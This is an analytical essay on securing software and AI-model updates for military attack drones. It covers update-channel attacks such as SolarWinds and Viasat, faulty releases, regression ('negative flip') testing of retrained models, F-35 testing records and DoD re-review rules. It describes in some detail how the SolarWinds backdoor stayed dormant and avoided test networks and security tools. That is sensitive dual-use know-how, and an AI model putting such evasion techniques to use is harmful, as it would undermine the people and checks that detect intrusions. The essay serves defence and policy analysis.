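In November 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Ensuring Government Use of Secure Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which told federal agencies to treat drones as both aircraft and computer systems when buying them. According to Executive Gov, its requirements include secure and verifiable software updates, encryption of stored and transmitted data, and a way to lock or wipe a drone remotely. The memo is meant for government purchases in general rather than for weapons. At the front, jamming could block a command to wipe a drone just as it blocks the pilot's signal.

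The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (January 29, 2026) puts more weight on speed. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds, except those that collect intelligence, and accepts that buying them quickly and in large numbers will increase cybersecurity risk. Colonels and officers of equivalent rank who are authorized to buy, test and train with small drones can operate them without a cybersecurity authorization if the drone, its controller and any attached screens never connect to the military's network. Drones that do connect need two separate approvals.

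This rule does more to keep drones from compromising the network than to prevent bad updates. The memo makes commanders responsible for protecting the data on their drones, but it has no rules on signing, secure start-up or where updates come from. An isolated drone still gets new software, usually through a laptop or a memory card. The rule covers only military networks, so a controller that downloads updates from a maker's public website would apparently still comply.

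## Recorded attacks on update channels, and updates that failed

In November 2026, hackers attacked Quantum Systems, the German company that makes the Vector reconnaissance drone. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* that the hackers planted malware in updates for Qbase, the mission-control software that Ukrainian and German forces use with the company's drones. The Italian security blogger Fadda (2026) writes in *L'aggiornamento che non doveva arrivare* that they had taken over an update server and tried to push a tampered file through it. The German military then grounded the drones, according to Paganini (2026) in *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack*.

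The company confirmed the attack but said it had failed and there was "no risk". Fadda calls it one of the rare public cases of a successful attack on a defense supplier. Both could be right, because hackers who put a file on the server have broken into the company even if no customer's computer accepts the file. Germany still lost the use of its drones for a time. An enemy who only wants to ground drones may not need working malware if the owner can't quickly rule it out.

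Four months earlier, an attacker hijacked the website address of CubePilot, an Australian maker of flight controllers, by taking control of the settings that tell browsers which server belongs to cubepilot.org. Customers who visited the site on July 24 may have reached the attacker's server instead. SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026) reports that the attacker also obtained valid security certificates for the company's sites, so an encrypted connection would have looked normal. CubePilot regained control the same day. It told customers not to install firmware downloaded on July 24 or 25 until it had checked the files. No one has shown that the files were altered. A signature on the firmware itself would have exposed a changed file even though the connection appeared secure.

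### Servers behind Russian drone firmware

In July 2025, hackers stopped the distribution of "1001", firmware that a Russian volunteer group makes for drones from the Chinese company DJI. It removes DJI's limits on height and distance, lets a drone fly without GPS, and turns off the signal that DJI detection equipment picks up. The group doesn't publish the firmware. Service centers install it from special laptops, called terminals, which receive new versions from the group's servers.

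The group said in a statement that the hackers broke into those servers, put false messages on the terminals and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The group told service centers to disconnect their terminals and said the firmware was intact. It later said it had found no changes in the versions installed during the week before the attack.

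More than 400 centers used the system, and the group claimed to have converted 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025. In *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, Shakirov estimates from such claims that a pause would delay 500 to 560 drones a day. At that rate, a week's outage would delay 3,500 to 3,900 drones, but those already converted would keep flying. The Record later described the outage as brief.

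Almost everything known about the 1001 attack comes from its victims, who had reason to play down the damage but little reason to invent a break-in. It is therefore better supported than an attack reported later that month, which hackers claimed had crippled the Russian drone maker Gaskar Group but the company said had not disrupted its work. Nobody had claimed responsibility for the 1001 attack when Shakirov wrote about it, though he thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess.

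A second distribution server, or copies of the firmware on memory cards, would have helped more than signatures, which can't keep a server running. But the group had limited distribution to keep the firmware from Ukraine, so every service center depended on the same few machines.

Ukraine did claim a similar attack in February 2024. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024) says that servers behind another Russian firmware project stopped working, and the software then treated its users as outsiders and locked them out. The agency called its data preliminary and said that controlling drones from their remotes was "probably impossible". Shakirov describes a smaller effect, in which users could not update their controllers. If the agency was right, the project's mistake was making installed software depend on a distant server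 for permission to run.

### Viasat: management access to every modem

The attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, did far more damage. It began on February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* quotes Ukrainian officials who described a "huge loss in communications". The European Union blamed Russia in a declaration that Norway joined, according to the Norwegian foreign ministry's notice *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022).

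Viasat has given two accounts of how this happened. In its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), Viasat said the attackers entered through a misconfigured VPN, a gateway that lets staff log in remotely. From there they moved into the network that manages the modems and sent legitimate commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Viasat said then that it had no evidence anyone had misused its normal process for distributing software.

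In August 2023, Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said that the attackers had reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send the modems a wiper, malware that erases memory. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that Viasat still did not know how the attackers had first got through the VPN. They had found a working login after several failed attempts.

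The two accounts call for different safeguards. If the attackers sent a new program, each modem could have rejected it for lack of a signature, provided the signing key was not on the server they used. If they sent legitimate commands, a signature check on software would not have stopped them, and Viasat would have needed a limit on what one login could do. For example, if changing more than 500 modems an hour from one server had required a second person's approval, the attackers could have reached only 375 without it in the roughly 45 minutes during which most of the modems dropped off the network.

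The Italian contractor Skylogic ran the VPN, Valentino reported in *Aerospace America*. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who took apart one of the damaged modems, told the magazine that nobody should be able to compromise a whole network from a single point of access. A drone force with dozens of suppliers faces the same risk from every company that can log in to its servers.

The attackers also obstructed the repair by flooding Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that lost their connection could not rejoin. Viasat could repair some modems over the air, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements for others. A force that can repair its drones only through the update channel would have similar difficulty restoring them once an enemy had broken into that channel.

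### SolarWinds: malware with a valid signature

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. In 2020 it sent customers updates that contained a backdoor, hidden code that gave outsiders remote access. The US government identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021).

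SolarWinds found that the attackers had broken into its automated build system and inserted their code while the system was turning source code into a finished program. They did not change the stored source code, where programmers might have noticed. They made a trial run in October 2019, months before the real attack. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* explains that the insertion probably came before the signing step, so SolarWinds itself signed the backdoor. Google Cloud lists several tampered updates that were signed between March and May 2020 and posted on SolarWinds's official download site.

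Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded the compromised updates, but the company estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update or installed it on a server with no internet connection, and the attackers ignored most of the rest.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. It stayed inactive until its file was at least 12 days old, so a drone team that tested a new version for three days would have seen nothing wrong. It also shut down if the network's name looked like a test network's or if it found certain security programs running. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about eight months after the first tampered release.

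SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different logins, and compares the results. To go unnoticed, an attacker has to break into all three and make the same change in each. A drone force could use this method to build its code and to package the code and model into one file. The method would work less well for training, because two training runs on the same images rarely produce identical weights, so a difference would not prove tampering.

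### Reports of harmful code on captured drones

Russian units reuse Ukrainian drones that jamming has brought down. In 2025, a Russian project that trains drone operators warned on Telegram that some of these drones carried malware. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* lists three versions of the malware. One burns out the USB port of the computer connected to the drone. Another blocks any attempt to install new firmware. The third stays hidden until the drone flies again, then lets Ukrainian forces take control of it or find its new operator.

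There is little evidence for the story, which spread through pro-Ukrainian users on X. The Euromaidan Press article *Forbes* shows that a much-cited Forbes analysis relied on a social media video and a Reddit post about it. Neither article reports that an independent laboratory examined an infected drone.

Some of the claims are easier to believe than others. A flight controller that accepts only firmware signed by its owner needs no virus to refuse a Russian version, and a frustrated technician might well describe such a controller as infected. Burning out a port would probably take extra circuitry as well as code. Reporting the operator's position would require a radio link that still worked after the drone had changed hands.

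Even so, the warning describes a real weakness in workshops on both sides. If a unit uses the same laptop to read captured drones and update its own, malware could spread from the captured drones to the unit's. A separate laptop for captured equipment would prevent that at little cost.

### CrowdStrike and the cost of haste

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of computers with a faulty update. Its Falcon software watches Windows computers for signs of hacking. CrowdStrike sends it small data files about new methods of attack several times a day, for the same reason that a drone force updates its threat data.

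CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between one type of data file, which could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, and the program on the computer, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it, and the mismatch caused no trouble in tests or in several real releases. One of the new entries on July 19 required a specific value for the 21st, so the program tried to read an item that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. The automatic checker had approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply 21.

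CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that in those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The corrected file alone did not revive computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

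CrowdStrike treated these files as data rather than code and did not release them in stages. It now sends each one to a small group first and lets customers choose when to receive it. A program can fail without any change to its code when it receives data it has never had to handle. Drone forces may still be tempted to skip staged release for new settings and threat data, because these updates appear to leave the tested software unchanged.

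### Dhahran and the cost of delay

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defense battery had failed to track the missile because of a software fault. The Army had already fixed the fault in a new version of the software, but it didn't arrive until the next day.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact value in binary, and the computer kept only 24 bits, so each count was wrong by about a ten-millionth of a second. The error grew for as long as the system stayed on. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) calculates how far it shifted the area where the radar looked for an incoming Scud:

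| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the radar looked in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Army received Israeli data showing the problem on February 11 and released a fix on February 16. The fix took ten more days to reach Dhahran because the Army had to arrange wartime air and ground transport. Delivery took two-thirds of the 15 days, so faster programming could have saved five days at most.

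A message telling crews to restart the Patriot could have arrived much sooner. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. On February 21, the Army warned users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but it didn't say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody ran the system for that many hours. GAO notes that the Army could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli figures. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the radar searching in the right place, although the Patriot might still have missed the Scud. Crews waiting for a new AI model for their drones need the same kind of advice, such as not to trust an empty screen where the enemy is putting tires on tanks.

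### Weak administration and common failure

| Case | What attackers reached, or what failed | Main source of the facts | Would a signature check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Systems, 2026 | Update server | The company and press reports | Yes, if the signing key was elsewhere |
| CubePilot, 2026 | Website address settings | The company | Yes for altered firmware, no for stolen passwords |
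| 1001 firmware, 2025 | Distribution servers | The developers | No |
| Viasat, 2022 | Management network and update server | The company | Only if the attackers sent unsigned software |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build system | The company and outside investigators | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Testing and release | The company | No |
| Patriot, 1991 | Delivery | GAO | No |

All five attacks exploited weaknesses in how the channel was administered. The attackers gained control of a login, a server or an account setting, and no source describes anyone breaking a signature or a cipher. Public cases may exaggerate this pattern, since a force that never notices the theft of a signing key can't report it. Still, a drone force that already signs its updates would probably gain more from stricter logins and a second person's approval for each release than from stronger cryptography.

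A single channel also makes failures happen together. Suppose 5% of releases disable every drone that installs them. A force that sends each release to all 1,000 of its drones has a 5% chance of losing them all each time. If it splits them into ten groups of 100 that run separately developed software, it still loses an average of 50 drones per round of updates. The chance that at least one group fails rises to 40%, but the chance that all ten fail is close to zero. However, separate software costs more to maintain and gives attackers more servers to try.

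Sending one version out in stages has smaller drawbacks. If 20 drones fly it first and the fault shows at once, the force temporarily loses the use of 20 drones instead of 1,000, but the other 980 get each version late. Using the earlier exposure formula with weekly updates, a four-week mapping time and a carry-over of 0.5, a one-day wait raises the share of time the enemy can exploit a weakness from 6.3% to 7.1%. The wait also avoids losing about 1.4% of the time to bad releases, which outweighs the added exposure. A two-day wait raises exposure to 8.0%, an increase slightly larger than the average saving, though a commander might accept that to avoid having every drone grounded on the same day.

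Waiting before updating the remaining drones helps only if the first ones updated are flown and somebody reports the results. CrowdStrike could see within minutes that computers were dropping offline, but a drone in a crate gives no sign that its new software is broken.

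## What test evidence is lost when a version changes

The tested baseline is an exact version together with the test evidence for it. The evidence applies to that version, so when an update replaces it, at least some of the evidence stops being valid. Trying the new version on 20 drones first will reveal a crash, but it probably won't reveal that the new model marks one tractor in 200 as a tank. A team can find faults that rare only by running many trials.

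### How many trials one version needs

Suppose a ministry wants to be 95% confident that a drone locks on to the wrong kind of vehicle in fewer than 1% of attacks. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* attacks in a row without a wrong lock would be 0.99^n. The team needs a run long enough to push that chance below 5%:

0.99^n < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 trials without a failure. Dividing three by the failure-rate limit approximates the number of trials needed, giving 300 here and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

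| Wrong locks must be below | Trials per version | Per year, monthly updates | Per year, weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 | 15,548 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 35,940 | 155,740 |

These figures assume that trials of earlier versions don't count and that every version passes at the first attempt. One wrong lock raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473. Good systems will often need the longer test, because a drone with a true wrong-lock rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one wrong lock in 299 trials. At 20 minutes a flight, 299 trials take about 100 hours of flying, and a force that updates weekly would need that much flying every week for each type of drone.

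The trials must also resemble the attacks the drone will make. Flying past the same tank 299 times on a sunny afternoon shows almost nothing about how the drone will perform in snow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, notes that physical tests are limited by the scenarios they cover and simulations by how faithful they are. It concludes that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change".

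### Why retraining puts more in doubt than a code change

An engineer who edits ten lines of flight code can compare the old and new programs, trace which functions use those lines and retest those functions. This method can fail, as CrowdStrike's crash showed, but the engineer can at least prove that most of the code is identical.

Retraining can change every weight in the network, and each answer depends on a great many of them. Nobody can point to the part that recognizes trucks and show that training on the new pictures of tires didn't affect it. So the team can't assume that any skill is intact without testing it.

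*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If each copy is right on half of the images where they differ, replacing one with the other corrects errors on 5.2% of the test images and introduces errors on another 5.2%. A team that looks only at the overall score would miss both changes. Researchers call a change from right to wrong on an image a negative flip.

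The table shows negative flips as a share of all test images, first with ordinary training and then with the best result from a method designed to reduce them. The first four rows come from Yan and colleagues, and the last comes from *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025). Where an update added classes, the figures cover only images of the old classes.

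| What changed | Error rate, old to new | Negative flips, ordinary training | Negative flips, special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the random start | 30.2% to 30.3% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Larger network | 30.2% to 25.9% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Twice as many training images | 28.6% to 23.7% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 500 classes added to 500 | 19.3% to 23.7% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Classes added (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.6% to 28.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |

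The larger network is better overall, but it misclassified about one image that the smaller network had got right for every two errors it corrected. Adding classes caused the most new errors, and a force might add classes so that its model can tell wooden decoys from tanks or recognize a new kind of drone. Ricci and colleagues explain that when more classes share the same space, each old class wins by a smaller margin, so a slight shift can change the model's answer.

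Starting from existing weights does not prevent a new model from failing on cases the old one got right. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained network twice on photographs of plants and animals, the first model classified 7.8% of the test images correctly that the second got wrong. They also found such errors when they trained the new model directly from the old model's weights.

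These networks make far more mistakes than a ministry would accept in a weapon, and a network that is rarely wrong can't have many negative flips. In the first row of the table, about a fifth of the new copy's mistakes were ones the old copy did not make. If the same share held for a drone that locks on to the wrong vehicle in 1% of attacks, new mistakes would affect 0.2% of attacks, which is still twice the rate that 3,000 clean trials are meant to rule out.

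### Training that protects old successes

The method that Yan and colleagues propose, focal distillation, makes the new model imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. For each training image it adds a penalty to the usual training error:

Penalty = (α + β × c) × ½ ‖z_new − z_old‖²

Here z_new and z_old are the raw scores that the two models give to the possible classes, and *c* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from the old model is six times as large on images it got right as on images it got wrong. Raising β to 20 brought negative flips back up to 6.9%, worse than ordinary training, so β needs to be set carefully. The method also loses a little accuracy, with the larger network's error rate at 26.3% instead of 25.9%.

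Averaging the answers of 16 networks worked even better. It cut negative flips to 1.7% when both the old and new versions were 16-network groups. But it takes about 16 times as much computing, which is too much for a $100 computer on an attack drone.

Ricci and colleagues deal with added classes by giving them a bonus during training and removing it afterward. To overcome the bonus, the model has to learn to recognize the old classes by a wider margin. They also train the new model to imitate the old one on images the old one got right, and to imitate a separately trained model on the new classes.

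All of these methods work against the reason for updating. Focal distillation penalizes some departure from the old model even on images the old model got wrong, so it might preserve the blind spot for tires. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) reports a related danger for seven image networks that their developers had trained to resist small, malicious changes to the pixels. Even when the replacement resisted attacks better on average, attacks succeeded against it but not against the old network on roughly 2% to 6% of test images.

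Angioni and colleagues then applied focal distillation to ten such updates. Ordinary negative flips fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but the share of images newly vulnerable to attack rose by 11 points. In the worst case, attacks fooled the network on 84% of the images, compared with 41% after a plain replacement, probably because the training used no attacked images. When the researchers added attacked images, the networks kept nearly all their resistance, though new vulnerabilities fell by only 0.2 points on average. A drone team that uses such a method should therefore test the updated network on disguised tanks as well as ordinary ones.

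### Reusing evidence from earlier versions

Starting from zero each time discards real information, since this week's model usually resembles last week's. Bayesian statistics offers a way to use it, by combining earlier evidence with new results. In a simple scheme, a clean trial of the previous version counts as a fraction *d* of a new trial, a trial of the version before that counts as *d*², and so on. If every version gets *k* clean trials, the total settles at k/(1 − d). Setting that total to 299 gives the number of new trials needed:

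| Value of a trial of the previous version | New trials per version | Per year, weekly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 15,548 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 7,800 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 1,560 |

The saving depends entirely on *d*, which nobody can determine from the model's weights. A team could estimate *d* from how often past updates broke something, but that estimate would be unreliable for an unusual update, such as a switch to a new network design.

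A second calculation shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. Say the old version passed 299 clean trials, and the team is 90% sure that the update left the rate of wrong locks unchanged. If the team assumes that a bad update could have any failure rate from 0 to 100%, just 13 clean trials bring its confidence back to 95%, because most bad updates would fail almost at once. If it assumes instead that a bad update fails 3% of the time, it needs 57 clean trials, even though the old evidence is the same.

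**Replaying recorded missions** gives more direct evidence. The team runs both versions on the same stored video and looks for negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If it finds none in 1,000 separate scenes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such scenes flip. Replay takes few resources, but 1,000 frames of one tank don't count as 1,000 separate scenes. The recordings also show only what the camera saw while the old version was flying. If the new version would have turned the drone two seconds earlier, the rest of the video no longer applies. A team that tests 52 versions a year on the same recordings will also tend to pick versions that happen to do well on them, so it needs fresh scenes regularly.

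Replay also requires the test program to stay the same. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 under four settings on 506 pairs of videos, each with one physically possible scene and one impossible scene. They then changed how the test program scored the videos, but left the model's weights unchanged. The results of 214 pairs changed, 114 for the worse and 100 for the better. Reported accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the model judged fewer pairs correctly (226, down from 228). Accuracy rose because the figure excludes ties between settings, and more pairs tied after the change.

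Keeping some parts of the system fixed preserves the test evidence for those parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends surrounding a learned component with a monitor and a simpler, verified controller that takes over when the monitor detects a violation. On a drone, the monitor could stop any attack outside a set area. Retraining the recognition model would not change that rule or the code that enforces it, so earlier tests of the monitor would still count. But the rule covers only position, so the drone would still depend on the retrained model to distinguish a tank from a tractor inside the area.

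### Looking for regressions with little time

Much of the recent work on testing updates concerns language models, which companies replace often. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model or its data sources change. A drone team could do the same with every disguise that has fooled its drones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's Claude on programming tasks in a small manual trial. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks requiring a strict output format broke more often, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

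The order of the tests matters when there is no time to run them all. *RiskBlend* (2026) combines several signs of risk to put the cases most likely to have regressed first, and learns how much weight to give each sign from a separate set of examples.

It would be more convenient to detect regressions in use from the model's own signals. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this on six updates of openly available language models and found no signal that worked in every case. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence predicted regressions well among questions the old model had answered correctly, scoring 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in the field nobody knows which answers the old model got right, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.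 Yan and colleagues found something similar with images. Negative flips tended to be uncertain cases but couldn't be clearly separated from the rest.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe brought a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. Doing this on a drone would mean storing and running two models, and would give the enemy another chance to exploit the old model's weaknesses.

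### Crews who trust the wrong version

An update can invalidate both test evidence and what crews have learned from experience about when to trust their software, because both apply to a particular version.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this with a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Paid online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Its mistakes followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares. Players could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose a perfect but slow calculation that paid nothing. Always accepting earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong.

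Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players earned more when the update only removed mistakes. But when it also introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin used to judge correctly, they earned less than players whose Marvin never improved.

The payments help explain the result. A player who knew the pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Wrongly trusting Marvin just once cost 16 cents. With a milder penalty, the more accurate version might have raised earnings despite its new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues chose a harsh penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, and deciding which vehicle to attack is one of them.

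A drone crew that has learned to inspect every pile of tires by eye may relax after an update that recognizes tanks with tires on them. If the new model has started to miss tanks under trees, the crew has no reason to look there. Units that fly two versions side by side for a few weeks have a harder task, because they must remember which drone makes which mistakes. Showing the version on the pilot's screen, with a short note on what it now misses, would help, though the note can list only the regressions the team has found.

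Bansal and colleagues also tried a training penalty for new mistakes, similar in aim to focal distillation, on predictions about crime, hospital deaths and credit. The penalty at first made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility further could reduce accuracy.

### The F-35's frequent releases

The F-35 fighter provides the best public record of how frequent updates affect a military system. Air Force Times (2020) reported that in 2018 the program replaced its large, roughly annual updates with smaller, more frequent ones. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees weapons tests independently of the programs, has tracked the results since then.

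In its report for fiscal year 2020, DOT&E wrote that the plan to deliver new software every six months "is not working". Changes meant to add functions or fix faults often made the software less stable or harmed other functions. The final package, which combined the flight software with supporting data and tools, received little or no testing before it reached combat units, and some problems were discovered only there. The program later moved to a 12-month cycle, but the next version, 30R08, still ran late. The operational testers stopped testing it in February 2024 because it was unstable and had too many faults.

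| Version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | First test flight to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | About 13 months |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months |

In fiscal year 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The office took this as a sign of inadequate regression testing. The program fielded no new combat capability that year. Bloomberg's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported the findings while F-35s were in combat.

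Simulation has not replaced the lost test evidence, because the simulator also has to be updated and checked. The F-35 simulation model that matches software version 30R08 was due for formal approval for use in testing in early fiscal year 2027, nearly five years after that software first flew. Records from service are also incomplete. Pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but they underreport these restarts, and the maintenance system does not log them automatically.

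The F-35 program scheduled software releases at a faster pace than its laboratories and test aircraft could match. A ministry that promises new models every week without enough test crews would make the same mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because an F-35 is far more complex than an attack drone and these reports cover its software in general, not retrained models. A drone team can also fly hundreds of tests for the price of a few fighter sorties.

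### Fewer independent testers

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). CBS News gave a higher starting figure of 118 civilians alone. Hegseth said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, as Military Times (2025) reported, and he expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

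Former officials disagreed about the harm from cuts to the Pentagon's test office. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted others who accepted that weapons might arrive sooner but feared the loss of independent oversight.

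A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effect in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report describes large cuts among the officers who assess individual programs. It found that the office had less capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems, almost four for each remaining employee. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that these include programs on a fast track that skips the usual steps for buying weapons, a growing category. Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

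GAO's finding is about what the office can check. It doesn't show that the cuts caused a particular weapon to fail in combat. The Pentagon ended its public weapons testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), so outsiders will now find such a link harder to establish. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived the earlier reports. Almost all the F-35 figures above come from reports of this kind.

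### When the enemy has already changed

Supporters of fast updates argue, with good reason, that the enemy's changes also invalidate the old evidence. If the old model passed its tests against bare tanks and the enemy then covers its tanks with tires, the results no longer apply, and keeping the old version would not preserve the performance they measured.

For missed tanks, this reply is often right. Suppose the old model finds 90% of bare tanks and 20% of tanks with tires, while the new one finds 85% and 70%. The new model does worse on bare tanks, but it finds more tanks overall if more than one in eleven has tires. The team can also confirm the improvement quickly. In 30 separate scenes with tires, the old model would find about 6 tanks and the new one about 21, a difference far too large to be chance.

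The reply is weaker for harm to anyone other than the enemy. Putting tires on tanks doesn't change what a tractor, an ambulance or a friendly truck looks like, so the old model's record of leaving them alone is still mostly valid. Retraining puts that record in doubt, and a test of 30 scenes is too small to replace it. Even if the new model makes no mistakes in 30 scenes with civilian vehicles, its true error rate could be almost 10%.

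A force in a hurry could therefore test an update's new abilities with less data than it uses to check the old ones. A few dozen scenes may be enough to show that the update finds the disguised tanks, but checking that it still ignores tractors takes hundreds of varied recordings, which the team can collect in advance. If the enemy attacks before the tractor check is finished, commanders could still release the new model for drones whose pilots confirm each target, and keep it off drones that choose targets themselves.

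## When a changed weapon must be reviewed again

Before a new version is authorized, it must pass its tests, officials must decide whether their earlier approval still covers the weapon, and lawyers must decide whether their earlier legal opinion does. If either no longer applies, the weapon needs a new policy or legal review, called a re-review. Requiring a re-review for every retrained model may delay an update for longer than the enemy's disguise lasts, but requiring none means a drone can gradually change into a weapon that nobody approved.

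### What US policy counts as a substantial change

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Unless an autonomous weapon belongs to one of a few exempt groups, it needs a senior review, in which three top officials must approve it before formal development and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

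A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both stages again if any of these "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the new version falls outside the scope of their approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where it is meant to operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy

The directive does not define "substantially", and the public can't use past decisions as a guide. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The armed services can ask a working group of Pentagon offices whether a system needs a senior review, but the answers are not public.

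The same directive requires weapons that engineers can change quickly. Testers must confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. The weapon must also work against adversaries who adapt. A drone that takes six months to retrain could therefore fail its review, but even retraining it in a week could require another review. If every weekly update counted as a substantial change, one type of drone would need 104 decisions a year, two per update, each by three senior officials.

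Changes that don't need a senior review still need tests. After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. How much they test depends partly on whether the change creates a new "operating state" or a new way of moving between states. For example, a drone might have states for searching, following and attacking. If a patch lets it return to searching after it loses a target, the whole system may need another operational test. Retraining its image-recognition model on pictures of tires adds neither, so it may look like a smaller change, but it could alter the model's output for any image.

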